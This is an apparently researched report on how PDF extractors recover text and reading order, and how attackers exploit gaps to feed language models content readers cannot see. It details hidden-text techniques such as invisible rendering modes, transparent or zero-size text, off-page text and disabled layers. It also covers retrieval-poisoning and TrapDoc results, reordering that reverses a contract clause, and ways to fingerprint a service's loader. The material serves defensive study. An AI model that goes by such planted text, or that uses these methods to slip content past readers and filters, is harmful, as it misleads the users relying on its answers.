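The bottom-up method assumes that text placed close together and in line belongs together. It also assumes that every character with a position is part of the page, because none of its grouping tests checks whether a reader can see the character. Both assumptions usually hold in PDFs made without intent to deceive, apart from cases like the short column.

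### How XY-cut divides the page

Other extractors start with the whole page and divide it along blank strips. Kempf traces this approach to a 1992 paper by Nagy and colleagues, who represented a page as an XY-tree. Each node is a rectangle, and each horizontal or vertical cut divides a rectangle into two smaller ones. A cut must not cross any text, so Nagy and colleagues found the possible cuts by scanning an image of the page for rows and columns of only white pixels.

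Recursive XY-cut applies the same operation to each new rectangle until it finds no more suitable gaps. A simple version works like this:

```
order(region):
    if a wide enough blank strip runs from top to bottom:
        split the region at the widest such strip
        order(left part)
        order(right part)
    else if a wide enough blank strip runs from side to side:
        split the region at the widest such strip
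        order(upper part)
        order(lower part)
    else:
        output the text line by line
```

On a page with two plain columns, the gutter is a blank strip from top to bottom. The algorithm splits the page there and outputs the left column before the right. This works whichever column the stream painted first, and even if one is shorter than the other.

A heading across the full width of the page blocks the gutter between columns, so the algorithm has to make a horizontal cut first. If the widest horizontal gap is just below the heading, the cut separates the heading from the text below, and the algorithm can then split the columns correctly.

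But suppose a section ends at the same height in both columns, leaving a 24-point gap across the page, while the gap below the heading is only 20 points. The algorithm cuts the page at the section break, then divides the upper part into the heading and two half-columns, and the lower part into two more. It outputs the half-columns in the order upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right, whereas a reader would finish the left column before starting the right.

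An irregular gutter can cause a different failure. If a picture caption extends into the gutter, or the gutter shifts sideways halfway down the page, no straight empty strip runs from top to bottom. A horizontal cut may still divide the page into parts with straight gutters. Without a suitable horizontal gap, the algorithm treats both columns as one region and reads across them.

Working extractors add exceptions for such pages. PDF Oxide's *Reading Order & XY-Cut* describes several that its developers introduced after finding errors:

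- Tables inside body text can have rows that fill the gutter. When PDF Oxide looks for columns, it ignores pieces of text wider than 55 per cent of the region and pieces with only one character. It also estimates how much space text covers from the number of characters, because tabs can make a table row's box much wider than its words.
- Title and copyright pages can appear to have columns because their few lines start at different horizontal positions. PDF Oxide does not apply XY-cut if each apparent column has fewer than about ten pieces of text.
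- On some textbook pages, an earlier version detected the columns correctly but then sorted all the text again by row. One result was "accompaally", which joins the start of a word in the left column to the end of a word in the right. PDF Oxide now omits the second sort on pages with several columns.

The last error shows that a later step in the ingestion stack can undo the work of a good algorithm at an earlier step.

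XY-cut assumes, much as readers do, that blank space marks real divisions in the text. Nagy and colleagues measured that space in white pixels, which readers can also see. Software such as PDF Oxide instead measures the gaps between the boxes of extracted characters. If the file contains characters that do not appear on the rendered page, they may fill a gap that looks blank to a reader.

### Following the structure tree

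An extractor can skip these calculations if the PDF is tagged. The producer marks pieces of the content stream with numbers, and the structure tree lists those numbers under entries such as headings, paragraphs and table cells. The extractor goes through the tree in order and collects the corresponding text. A header drawn at the end of the stream can come first in the tree, and a paragraph that continues in the next column can stay whole.

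The tree can also specify whether side-by-side text belongs to a table or to columns. Software that creates a PDF from a word-processing document or a web page often already has this information, and recording it is more reliable than having an extractor infer it from gaps and alignment.

However, many extractors cannot count on having a tree. Bast and Korzen wrote in 2017 that producers rarely tag their files with such information, and almost never in enough detail for typical applications. Doubrov noted in 2026 that incomplete tags were still a problem.

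A tree may also have no effect if the software does not use it. PDFBox's ordinary text extractor accepts both tagged and untagged files but returns plain text, according to *How to extract structured text from PDF files* by IDRsolutions, which sells PDF software. To get the logical structure, a developer has to write separate code to read the tree. Two services built on PDFBox could therefore return text from the same tagged file in different orders.

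PDF has an older and more limited way to record the order of columns. A producer can divide an article into areas called beads, which Apache PDFBox can use to group text. If a page has two beads, PDFBox creates five groups: the text before the first bead, the first bead, the text between the beads, the second bead and the text after it. According to its documentation, most PDFs have no beads, so all the text goes into one group.

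Both features rely on the producer's declared order matching the page. An ordinary PDF viewer does not display the structure tree, so a sighted reader has no reason to notice if the tree puts a paragraph in the wrong place. The mistake can still mislead someone using a screen reader, which reads documents aloud.

### Predicting the order with a trained model

Layout models learn from example pages. Many work on an image of the page and identify regions such as headings, paragraphs, tables and captions. These regions are labeled rectangles that do not necessarily come in reading order, so a separate step has to arrange them.

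That step can use geometric rules like those in pdfminer.six or XY-cut, but it applies them to a few labelled regions instead of thousands of characters. If the software has recognised a table, for example, it can keep the rows together and still read the surrounding article by column. If it has recognised a page header, it can move the header to the start or leave it out.

A trained model can also predict the order. Kempf compared fixed rules with several learned methods, including logistic regression, which turns a set of measurements into a probability, and a transformer, the kind of neural network used in most language models. Such a model can estimate which block in each pair should come first. The software must then combine these estimates into a single order, even if they conflict. A model that receives all the blocks together can use more context, such as a heading above two paragraphs.

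Pypdf's developers accept that machine learning could produce good rules of this kind but say they will not add it to the library. They suggest using pypdf to supply information to a separate model. Docling has built-in layout models.

A learned method relies on pages resembling the examples in its training data. A legitimate but unusual design, such as a poster or a form with notes in the margins, may not. Software that finds regions in the page image but fills them with text stored in the PDF also relies on the stored text matching the image. Detecting a paragraph correctly does not fix a false character code inside it. When Liu and Ming tested Docling in text mode, 18 of their 25 extraction gaps still appeared in its output.

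### How accurate is the recovered order?

A page does not always have a single correct reading order. The pypdf documentation gives the example of a figure that interrupts a paragraph. An extractor could return the figure's text after the whole paragraph or where it appears on the page. The same choice arises with footnotes. Any accuracy score depends on which order the test's creators chose.

Kempf measured reading order with Kendall's tau, which checks whether each pair of text blocks comes in the same order in the output as in the reference. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The average normalised score in the thesis was 0.873, which means that about 6 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order if the normalised scale starts at −1, or about 13 per cent if it starts at 0.

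Finding the blocks was harder than ordering them. Kempf's program, based on XY-cut, detected about 51 per cent of the expected blocks perfectly, split about 13 per cent too often and split about 15 per cent too little. These results are from 2021, so they are a poor guide to the best current layout models. They still show why a score for order needs a score for block detection beside it, because two paragraphs merged into one block can contain an ordering error that a comparison of blocks would miss.

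A high share of correctly ordered pairs can also hide serious damage. If an extractor reads straight across two columns of ten lines each, 145 of the 190 possible pairs of lines (76 per cent) are still in the correct order, but no line is followed by the one that should come next. For a language model that has to connect the parts of a sentence split across lines, the order of neighbouring lines matters more than the average over all pairs.

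Liu and Ming (2026) compared tools more recently, on pages they designed to expose differences. Three of their 25 gaps concern reading order. Of the 16 processing stacks, four returned the altered order on one test, and eight did so on each of the other two, which used grids of two and three columns. The correct order in the two-column test was row by row, so a tool that read the left column first would fail, although that order would be right for a newspaper article. Because the test pages were small and difficult, the results do not give an error rate for ordinary documents.

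## How does text that no reader can see enter the extracted text?

Hidden text reaches a model when an extractor decodes a string without checking whether it is visible on the rendered page. This is the largest family of extraction gaps in Liu and Ming's catalogue, accounting for 11 of the 25.

### How Liu and Ming found the gaps

Liu and Ming derived their test cases from the Arlington PDF Model rather than from a list of known tricks. The model is a set of machine-readable tables that describe the format's objects, the values they can take and the constraints on them. Liu and Ming used a language model to look through these tables for places where two reasonable programs might treat the same file differently. They treated the results as hypotheses, kept those that could affect the page image or the extracted text, and turned them into 532 groups of test files.

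They ran these files through the open-source PDF engines in their study. In 154 groups, at least two engines produced different images or different text, ignoring white space. The extracted text differed in 72 of those groups.

Many of the 72 were variations on one weakness, so Liu and Ming grouped those with the same output and underlying mechanism and made one representative file for each group. The catalogue contains the 25 files that met three conditions: the visible page was stable, an extractor returned text that differed from that page, and one main mechanism explained the difference.

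This method detects disagreements between engines, so it could miss a construction that causes the same error in all of them. Liu and Ming do not present the catalogue as complete.

### What counts as exposed

The study covered 16 PDF processing stacks. Ten can render a page and extract its text: MuPDF, Poppler, Xpdf, PDFium, PDFBox, PDF.js, Ghostscript, and the commercial readers Adobe Acrobat, PDF Expert, and Foxit. The other six supply text to later software: pypdf, pdfminer, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, and the text modes of Docling and Unstructured.

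Each test file had a single page that isolated one gap. In the hidden-text files, the gap hid a meaningless marker that appeared in no other file. Liu and Ming compared the text extracted by each of the ten render-and-extract tools with the same tool's page image, first by OCR and then by eye, so no tool could fail merely because it rendered the page differently from another viewer. A tool counted as exposed only if its page image looked harmless and its extracted text contained the marker.

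For the six text pipelines, the marker only had to appear in the output. Liu and Ming recorded errors and missing text separately, because a crash does not show that an extractor checked whether the text was visible.

| Check the extractor omits | How the text is hidden | Gap | Tools exposed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint state | Rendering mode 3, which paints nothing | EG04 | 9 |
| Paint state | Rendering mode 7, which uses letters only as a clipping shape | EG11 | 9 |
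| Colour and opacity | White text on a white background | EG05 | 9 |
| Colour and opacity | Fully transparent text | EG08 | 10 |
| Size and scale | Font size close to zero | EG07 | 10 |
| Size and scale | Text matrix with no height | EG12 | 9 |
| Size and scale | Horizontal scaling close to zero | EG13 | 10 |
| Page and clipping bounds | Text outside the page | EG06 | 3 |
| Page and clipping bounds | Text outside the clipping path | EG09 | 8 |
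| Covering objects | An opaque object painted over the text | EG10 | 9 |
| Layer visibility | A layer switched off | EG14 | 6 |

The tools were exposed in 92 of these 110 tests. Of the 18 exceptions, 11 involved off-page text or switched-off layers. Among the text pipelines, pypdf and pdfminer returned all 11 hidden markers, and OpenDataLoader returned 8 despite its filters for hidden text.

Minimal test files can behave oddly, so Liu and Ming also put these eleven gaps, and three that replace visible text, into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looks. Each marker was recovered by at least one of the six pipelines. The gaps therefore work in a more ordinary file, though not every exposed tool would necessarily return the same text from it.

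### Six checks that an extractor can omit

#### Paint state

A PDF renderer paints no letters for text in rendering modes 3 and 7, but an extractor that does not track the rendering mode returns this text like any other.

Discarding all text in mode 3 would lose useful content. UniDoc's *How to add an invisible text layer for search*, a guide to a PDF programming library, recommends this mode for the searchable OCR text placed over a scanned page. If a scanned document has no other text, the extractor would return no text at all.

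The invisible text in a scanned PDF normally repeats the words in the page image. An attacker can insert text that doesn't match the image, and an extractor cannot detect the mismatch from the text strings alone because the visible words exist only as pixels.

Mode 7 doesn't determine whether text is visible either, because it turns the letters into a stencil for whatever the producer draws next. If the producer draws a photograph there, the reader sees letters filled with the photograph, and an extractor should return them. The letters are invisible if nothing is drawn there.

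Whether text stays hidden also depends on the PDF viewer. Sherlock (2018), in *Scanned PDF shows hidden text*, found that LibreOffice displayed the OCR text of scanned PDFs because it did not implement mode 3, the PDF rendering mode for invisible text.

#### Colour and opacity

The renderer paints white text like any other text, but readers can't see it against a white background. To detect this hidden text, an extractor has to know the colour behind each letter, because discarding all white text would also remove legible text, such as a white heading on a dark banner.

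Full transparency is easier to identify because the graphics state contains an opacity value, and zero means nothing shows, but all ten tools still returned the transparent marker. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, an article on hidden content in PDFs, gives watermarks and OCR text as legitimate uses of transparency. UniDoc instead uses mode 3 for OCR text, so an extractor meant to preserve OCR text may need to allow for both methods.

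#### Size and scale

Three gaps shrink the letters until nobody can read them. The extractor still returns the text because the character codes are unaffected.

Text shrunk until no reader can see it can take up very little room, because the advance after each glyph depends on the font size and the horizontal scaling. If the horizontal scaling is close to zero, each letter barely moves the text position, and a whole sentence can fit in the space of a full stop. A tiny font size has the same effect as long as the producer adds no extra spacing. A text matrix with no height, however, flattens the letters but can leave their widths unchanged.

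An extractor could ignore text below a minimum size, but OneOffTech points out that no size clearly separates invisible text from readable text. As the size increases, the same sentence goes from invisible to tiny to readable with effort. A high threshold would also remove legitimate small print.

Selecting everything on the page may not reveal hidden text to a reader. *TrapDoc* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2025) reports that most PDF viewers do not display text with a font size of zero, and that neither dragging the cursor over it nor searching for it reveals it. Transparent text can usually still be selected and searched.

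#### Page and clipping bounds

A PDF page has a MediaBox, which sets its full area, and can have a smaller CropBox, which sets the part that viewers display. A producer can place text at coordinates outside either box. Viewers don't display this text, but an extractor that doesn't compare its coordinates with the boxes still includes it in the output.

Only three of the ten tools returned the off-page marker, the lowest count for any hidden-text gap. By default, PyMuPDF ignores characters entirely outside the MediaBox (*Constants and Enumerations*). *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a study of hidden prompts in documents, found that pdftotext also omits such text, although ChatGPT could still read it.

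The check can remove legitimate text if it is too strict. A user reported on GitHub that they could no longer extract data from a file with PyMuPDF 1.21.1. The developers traced the problem to a new default that clipped text to the page. Their code kept a glyph only if its whole box lay inside the MediaBox, so it dropped letters that crossed the boundary even if they were mostly visible.

A clipping path is harder to check than the edge of a page. It can have any shape and change many times within a content stream, so an extractor has to track it and compare it with each glyph's position. Eight tools returned text that lay outside the path. Ordinary files also contain clipped text, such as the cut-off ends of long table entries.

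Liu and Ming found nothing directly equivalent to this gap in the earlier attack studies they compared. But Murray had already hidden text in a test PDF with a zero-size clipping area in 2025, so the idea was not new to research on detecting attacks.

#### Covering objects

An extractor decodes covered text before it reaches the command that draws the opaque object on top. To remove that text, it would have to go back and work out which letters the object covers, given the object's shape and opacity.

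Nine of the ten tools returned the covered marker. Text can also be covered by accident. OneOffTech gives the example of an image that floats over a paragraph, which looks like a layout mistake to a reader, although a parser still extracts the text underneath.

#### Layer visibility

PDF layers, formally called optional content groups, let a viewer show or hide parts of a page, such as the wiring or plumbing in a building plan. The renderer checks the document's settings and skips any layer that is turned off, but an extractor that doesn't check them will include that layer's text with the rest of the page.

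Leanpub's *How can I make the invisible OCR information on a scanned PDF* explains that the OCR text in a scan, which people also call a "hidden layer", belongs to the same layer as the rest of the page and is invisible because of mode 3. Software that respects layer settings therefore still returns OCR text, along with anything an attacker has hidden in mode 3.

Six tools returned text from the switched-off layer. According to Murray, pdftotext and PyMuPDF ignore such text, but ChatGPT could read it.

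The difficulty of a check does not fully explain whether developers include it. Checking whether a layer is off and checking whether text is transparent both require looking up a setting, but four tools avoided the layer gap and none avoided the transparency gap. Developers may think that layers and page bounds determine which content belongs to a page, while opacity is part of how that content looks.

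### Hidden text outside the eleven gaps

An extractor that made all six checks could still return hidden text. Murray created a font that draws a blank glyph for every character. Text in this font has a normal size, colour and position, and the renderer paints every glyph, but the reader sees nothing. Only examining the font's outlines or the finished page would reveal the hidden text.

Unicode also contains zero-width characters, which take up no visible space. OneOffTech tested parsers on a single PDF containing several kinds of hidden content, including these characters. In some cases, the parser turned them into ordinary spaces, which split visible words.

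Most of the open-source libraries in OneOffTech's test returned the invisible text. Some cloud services did not, probably because they convert the page to an image and run OCR. The test used only one file, but its result agrees with Liu and Ming's and comes from a partly different set of parsers, including PdfAct and LLMWhisperer.

The problem also occurs in Word files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes one from which the extractors markitdown and python-docx returned a hidden, false security certification as ordinary report text.

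### Where the hidden text lands

An extractor orders hidden text by the same rules as visible text, using either the stream order or the coordinates. If it sorts by position, text placed below the bottom edge of a page would usually come last in that page's output.

Where hidden text lands in the extracted text affects what it can do. Hidden text that comes out as a separate paragraph adds a claim to the document, while a few hidden characters next to a visible word can change a name or a number. Jin and colleagues note that text hidden behind an image tends to come out at the beginning or end of a paragraph, which makes it less likely to alter the sentences inside.

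Liu and Ming used LangChain, a framework for building applications around language models, to test a short addition to a PDF's text. LangChain offers several loaders, which read documents using different libraries. The test page displayed the code LARK-27, and the file also contained the suffix XQ9, flattened to zero height.

| Library used by the LangChain loader | Extracted text | What happened to the suffix |
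|---|---|---|
| pypdf | LARK-27XQ9 | Joined to the visible code |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | Joined to the visible code |
| PDFium | LARK-27XQ9 | Joined to the visible code |
| pdfminer | LARK-27XQ9 | Joined to the visible code |
| Docling, text mode | XQ9LARK-27 | Moved in front |
| Unstructured, fast mode | LARK-27X | Partly recovered |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Removed |

Only OpenDataLoader returned the code printed on the page. The other six loaders produced three different wrong codes from the same file. If this were an invoice number or a product code, the extracted text would contain no obvious sign that the extra characters were not printed. A developer could introduce or remove the error by changing only the loader.

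Liu and Ming also use these differences to identify which loader an application uses. They report that this file and a second one, which tests font decoding, together distinguish all seven loaders. But for each file, they list the same output for PDFium and pdfminer. Either the listed text omits a distinguishing detail, such as a line break, or the two files do not distinguish these two loaders.

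Many applications then divide the extracted text into chunks. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software stores these chunks, searches them when a user asks a question, and gives the most relevant ones to the model. Hidden text can affect the model only if the search selects a chunk that contains it.

Zhang, Go and colleagues (2024) tested this whole process with ChatChat, an application built on LangChain, in *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications*. They hid text in 14 PDFs, including software instructions and medication guides. The hidden text reached the model in 12 cases and produced the intended wrong answer in 10. In the two cases where it did not reach the model, it had disturbed the search, so ChatChat failed to retrieve the right passage.

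Zhang and colleagues optimised the hidden text against Mistral-7b, the small open model ChatChat was using, with access to its internal calculations. An attacker who controls only a PDF and does not know which model will process it would not have that advantage. The experiment is better evidence that hidden text can survive loading, chunking and retrieval than it is of a 10-in-14 success rate elsewhere.

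### TrapDoc and text mixed into the visible words

Jin and colleagues designed TrapDoc to expose people who hand an assignment to a language model without reading it. A teacher's PDF looks normal, but its extracted text also contains a false version of the assignment, which a language model wrote to resemble the original. TrapDoc distributes this version among the visible words, so a model given the PDF receives a mixture of the two. Its answer is meant to look plausible but prove wrong when checked against the visible page.

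Jin and colleagues tested two OpenAI models current in 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In one task, the models wrote programs from descriptions in PDFs. The researchers compared TrapDoc's false descriptions with other kinds of hidden text and measured how often the first program worked.

| Hidden text in the PDF | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| TrapDoc's false description | 6.9% | 3.2% |
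| The description of a different task | 0% | 0% |
| The original description with every sentence negated | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| A statement that the description is wrong | 66.9% | 13.2% |

A plausible alternative task did far more damage than a negated version of the real one. The description of a different task was especially effective, even without a command to ignore the visible text. The low score for o4-mini in the last row is partly due to 156 cases in which the model replied that it could not access the PDF.

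For the second task, the models summarised 300 news articles. Jin and colleagues wanted the summaries to keep the wording of a good answer while changing its meaning, but their scores do not show this clearly. They measured shared words with ROUGE-1 and similarity of meaning with BERTScore, and compared TrapDoc with hidden text from an unrelated article. For GPT-4.1, the drop in ROUGE-1 with TrapDoc was 56 per cent of the drop with the unrelated article, while the drop in BERTScore was only 29 per cent. By these measures, the wording changed more than the meaning. However, a manual check showed that summaries made from TrapDoc files often contained names that were not in the original article.

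The third task was to review 100 research papers. Jin and colleagues had no human reviews for comparison, so they used the models' reviews of the unaltered papers as the reference. They also asked people to assess ten reviews of one paper without telling them which kind of hidden text each file contained. The assessors consistently found problems in the reviews from TrapDoc files, such as evaluation measures that the paper never mentioned.

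TrapDoc works only if the model receives the PDF's stored text, and Jin and colleagues chose their two models partly because those models could read invisible text. The results therefore show what can happen after hidden text gets through, but not how often it gets through. TrapDoc also mixes false text into the real assignment, so a filter that removed the whole suspicious passage would remove the assignment too.

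### How often do document loaders return hidden content?

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of files on the loaders that bring documents into RAG systems. Their attacks included some that add content and others that obscure what a document already contains. They used an automated toolkit to apply 19 techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files, then ran the files through five popular loaders. Across 357 combinations, 74.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

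That figure is lower than the 84 per cent of tests in which Liu and Ming's ten tools returned hidden text, but the two are not comparable. Castagnaro and colleagues combined three file formats and counted attacks on existing content, so their figure is not a success rate for PDFs. Both figures also depend on which techniques the researchers chose. For example, adding more off-page tests to Liu and Ming's set would lower their rate without making any tool safer.

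Castagnaro and colleagues also tested six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and again reported high attack success rates. They could see only the inputs and outputs of the commercial services, so a successful attack showed that altered content had reached the answer but not which component had let it through.

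## How can visible text be extracted in the wrong order?

An extractor can return exactly the words on the page and still misinform a language model if it returns them in an order no reader would follow. Three of the 25 extraction gaps work this way. Liu and Ming (2026) describe the test pages in *Semantic Integrity Failures in Document-to-LLM Supply Chains*, another version of their study. In EG15, a few words on a single line are out of order in the content stream. EG16 uses a two-column grid and EG17 a three-column grid. Liu and Ming found no direct counterpart to either grid in earlier attacks on models that read PDFs.

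### Six tokens and three applicants

The page for EG16 shows six tokens in this arrangement:

| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A person reading across each row sees A B C D E F. The content stream paints the left column first, so an extractor that keeps stream order returns A C E B D F. An extractor that calculates the order from coordinates may return A B C D E F.

Letters make this look harmless. Suppose the same six positions hold a list of applicants and the decisions on their cases:

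| Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|
| Avery | Approved |
| Blake | Rejected |
| Casey | Deferred |

Without the headings, the extracted text is "Avery Blake Casey Approved Rejected Deferred". Casey's name comes directly before Avery's decision, so a model asked about Casey may answer "approved" instead of "deferred". This error can happen even though the file contains no extra words and the extractor dropped none.

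A model could avoid the mistake by matching each name with the decision in the same position, but this works only if every cell contains text. If Blake's case is still open and that cell is blank, the extracted text is "Avery Blake Casey Approved Deferred". The blank cell leaves no trace in the text, so matching by position gives Casey's decision to Blake. In a long table, the software that divides documents into chunks may also put the names in one chunk and the decisions in another, so the model could receive the decisions without the names.

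Pairwise order scores can miss this damage, just as they can miss interleaved columns. In the scrambled list, each name still comes before its own decision, so all three name-decision pairs would pass. *ParseBench* (2026), a benchmark for document parsers, uses a pairwise check but excludes tables from it.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that similarity scores average differences over a whole page, so one wrong digit barely affects the score of a long page. Its replacement score deducts at least ten points out of 100 for a single error that could mislead a reader, such as swapped column headers, however long the page is. Doulcet and colleagues work at LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, one of the tools that Liu and Ming tested.

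### A table and two columns can look the same to software

The six positions could also hold two short notices side by side:

| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| The library | The café |
| opens at nine | closes at six |
| every weekday. | on Sundays. |

Here the reader goes down the left column and then the right. Reading across gives the nonsensical "The library The café opens at nine closes at six". The order A C E B D F is correct for the notices, although it was wrong for the applicants.

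If the pieces of text on both pages have the same positions and sizes, an extractor that uses only this information must return the same order for both. That order will be wrong for at least one page, because reading across garbles the notices and reading down separates the applicants from their decisions.

Extractors distinguish tables from columns of prose by how they usually look. Columns of prose tend to have long lines close together, while tables tend to have short entries and more space between rows. Someone designing a page to mislead an extractor can choose spacing that suggests the wrong layout.

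Ruled lines or the structure tree could show the correct reading order, but many text extractors ignore the lines, and an attacker who creates the file can write a false order into the tree.

A person could tell the layouts apart by reading the words, so a language model might be able to choose the order. *Semantic-Guided Reading Order Reconstruction in Historical Armenian Newspapers with LLMs* (2026) tested this. On a measure of ordering error for which a random order scores about 0.5, a language model working alone scored 0.75. This is worse than chance and means that the model tended to reverse the correct order. The paper suggests that the model had probably seen little Western Armenian in training and that, without information about position, it grouped the text by theme, which conflicted with the columns. The result may not carry over to English or to stronger models, but it shows that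 ordering text by meaning can produce a sensible sequence that differs from the one on the page.

### Which tools return the wrong order?

Liu and Ming's results for the three gaps divide the 16 processing stacks into five groups. "Exposed" means the tool returned the altered order.

| Tools | EG15: one line | EG16: two columns | EG17: three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPDF, PDFBox, PDF.js, pypdf | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
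| PDFium, PDF Expert, OpenDataLoader | Clear | Exposed | Exposed |
| Adobe Acrobat | Clear | Exposed | Clear |
| Unstructured | Clear | Clear | Exposed |
| Poppler, Xpdf, Ghostscript, Foxit, pdfminer, LlamaParse, Docling | Clear | Clear | Clear |

Several of the open-source libraries' results follow from their default rules. MuPDF, PDFBox and pypdf output text in stream order. PDFium sorts text within each line, which fixes EG15 but doesn't change the column order of the two grids.

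Acrobat and Unstructured are harder to explain because each failed on only one of the grids, and a tool that simply followed the stream would have failed on both. Some form of layout analysis probably changed the result when the number of columns changed. The test cannot show what that analysis was, because an extractor would return the same altered order in EG16 whether it followed the stream or mistook the grid for two columns of prose.

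A clear result may also depend on the test page's row spacing. The library pdfminer avoided all three gaps, but its grouping rules, as implemented in pdfminer.six, would produce the column order on a grid with ordinary single-spaced rows. If the stream painted the left column first, pdfminer.six would put all the names in one box and all the decisions in another, and output the left box before the right.

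### Reversing the meaning of a clause

Reordering can also change the meaning of a sentence. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* demonstrates this with a slide in PowerPoint, a format that, like PDF, prescribes no reading order. The slide contains three text boxes that together read "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning that the contractor must cover the client's losses. From the altered file, common extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor". The extracted sentence is fluent and uses the same words as the slide, but it puts the obligation on the client.

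The same study shows why sorting by position is not a sufficient defence. It tested five extractors on a slide with four boxes in two rows, which a person would read as A B C D. The right-hand box in each row was slightly higher than the left-hand box, but the rows were still obvious.

| Extractor | Order returned | Rule it appears to follow |
|---|---|---|
| python-pptx, Apache Tika | C A D B | The order of the boxes in the file |
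| markitdown, unstructured | B A D C | Strict sorting by height, then from left to right |
| Docling | A B C D | The visible rows |

The coordinates were accurate, but strict sorting ordered the boxes by a negligible difference in height instead of following the arrangement a reader sees. An attacker who writes the file controls both the coordinates and the stored order, so they can make either method extract the text in the wrong order. Grouping boxes into rows with some tolerance for height differences helps, but an attacker may be able to exceed the tolerance without a person noticing that the row is uneven.

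Misplacing a single word can also change a document's meaning. In another example from the study, a Word document contains the sentence "the contract is valid", and a floating text box places the word "not" before "valid". Markitdown leaves out the box. Docling puts "not" after the paragraph, where it no longer negates anything. Different programs may also display the floating box in different places, so there may be no single correct visible order.

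In October 2026, the study tested the reversed clause ten times on each of several AI products. Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot adopted the reversed meaning every time, and Claude did so five times. Coding agents, which can run programs to inspect a file, did much better. GitHub Copilot CLI was wrong three times and Codex twice, while Claude Code and Google's Antigravity made no errors. The study attributes the difference to the agents' ability to unpack the file and read the coordinates. It used only a few documents for each kind of attack, so the trials are better evidence of how consistently these products handled those particular files than of how they would handle slides in general.

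### Can visible fragments form an instruction?

In principle, an extractor could create a command by reordering visible text. It could take phrases that are harmless where they appear on the page, perhaps in different cells or columns, and join them into a sentence addressed to the model.

Software sometimes joins unrelated visible words into a new phrase. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044*, researchers reportedly traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to a digitization error that merged unrelated words. The term seems to have entered AI training data and later appeared in scientific papers, and tests indicated that models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce it. That phrase was an accident, but the reversed clause on the slide shows that an attacker can create one deliberately. The clause contained only three words, however, and gave the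 model no instructions.

There is little evidence for a complete attack of this kind. Liu and Ming did not put any instructions in their files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's CrackedPDFs, a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions, comes closer. Some of its files split an instruction into several text objects, break up its meaning, or use an acrostic, in which the initial letters spell a message. But these instructions were hidden, and the benchmark's validation process checked that they did not show on the rendered page. The experiments also tested only whether detectors could recognise the files, not whether a language model would reassemble the instructions and follow them.

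One result from Thienpreecha and Subramanian suggests that a fragmented message can be hard to detect. They tested their main detector on attack types left out of its training. For acrostics, they compared each altered file with a harmless version of the same document. The detector scored the altered file higher in only 42.4 per cent of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. It did well on several other types, so fragmentation does not always prevent detection, and the result does not show how the detector would treat fragments that a reader can see.

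It is also hard to write visible text that becomes a command when reordered. The words must read naturally on the page and form a clear instruction in the order the extractor returns, with no stray text in between. Each extra word makes this harder, and another extractor may return a third order that means nothing. By contrast, a single swap may be enough to change who owes money to whom. On present evidence, reordering therefore looks better suited to planting false facts than to issuing commands.

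A filter that runs on the same extracted text the model receives would have a chance of detecting the assembled command, but one that uses a different extractor might get only the harmless phrases.

### What limits the attack?

#### The attacker has to predict the extractor

In Liu and Ming's tests, fully transparent text reached the output of all 16 processing stacks, but none of the three altered orders worked on seven of those stacks. An attacker who knows nothing about the software that will process the PDF would therefore be more likely to succeed with hidden text than with reordered text.

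Attackers can improve those odds. A single file, such as the slide with the reversed clause, can mislead both extractors that follow the stored order and those that sort strictly by height. An attacker may also be able to find out how a service reads PDFs. Liu and Ming made a four-page test file, with the three-column grid on one page, and each of the 16 stacks produced a different combination of outputs from it. They warn that, with a deployed service, such a test can suggest a type of software but cannot reliably identify the exact library. The attacker also has to see the service's answers, which is easy with a public chatbot but usually not with a company's internal invoice system.

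#### The model may repair the text

People can often understand a sentence with its words out of order, and language models can too, to some extent. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled expressions that have a single conventional order. The models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the exact order. Understanding the general meaning may be enough for summarizing a document, but not for reading a table or a contract, where the order can determine which facts are true.

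Other software can be much more sensitive to text order. In *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification*, Creo (2025) cut a text classifier's accuracy from 93.6 to 50.4 per cent, roughly chance, by changing only the order of the text extracted from PDFs.

Putting sentences in the wrong order can cause errors even when each sentence is intact. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) rearranged the sentences in descriptions of children with suspected appendicitis without changing the clinical facts. On the rearranged cases, Llama-3.1-8b was 47.5 per cent accurate, and MedGemma-4b-it identified only 12.8 per cent of the children who had appendicitis. Both models are small, with about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

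The October trials with the slide are more recent and closer to the attack. They also point to a limit that better language skills may not remove. A model has a reason to repair "The library The café opens at nine closes at six" because it is obviously broken. But "Client indemnifies Contractor" is a normal contract term, so the model can't tell from the sentence alone that the order is wrong. It needs other evidence, such as the coordinates, an image of the page or a contradictory clause elsewhere in the document.

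#### Honest documents fail in the same way

Vision models, which read page images rather than stored text, also make reading-order errors on non-malicious files. *CHURRO* (2025) examined a sample of 50 outputs and found major reading-order errors in 42 per cent of those from a small vision model. The pages were historical documents, which are harder to read than most modern PDFs. A model trained specifically on such documents still made major errors in 16 per cent of its outputs.

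An attacker can therefore plausibly blame a reversed clause on the extractor. A checker that reports every change of order will also flag many innocent files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* proposes a checker that avoids most of these false alarms by ignoring changes in the order of whole lines if the words stay the same. The paper's reversed clause can pass this check, because each of the three text boxes may count as a separate line.

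## How can visible text be extracted as different words?

An extractor may return words that are not on the page even if the PDF has no hidden text and every line is in the proper order. The error occurs when the extractor converts character codes to Unicode.

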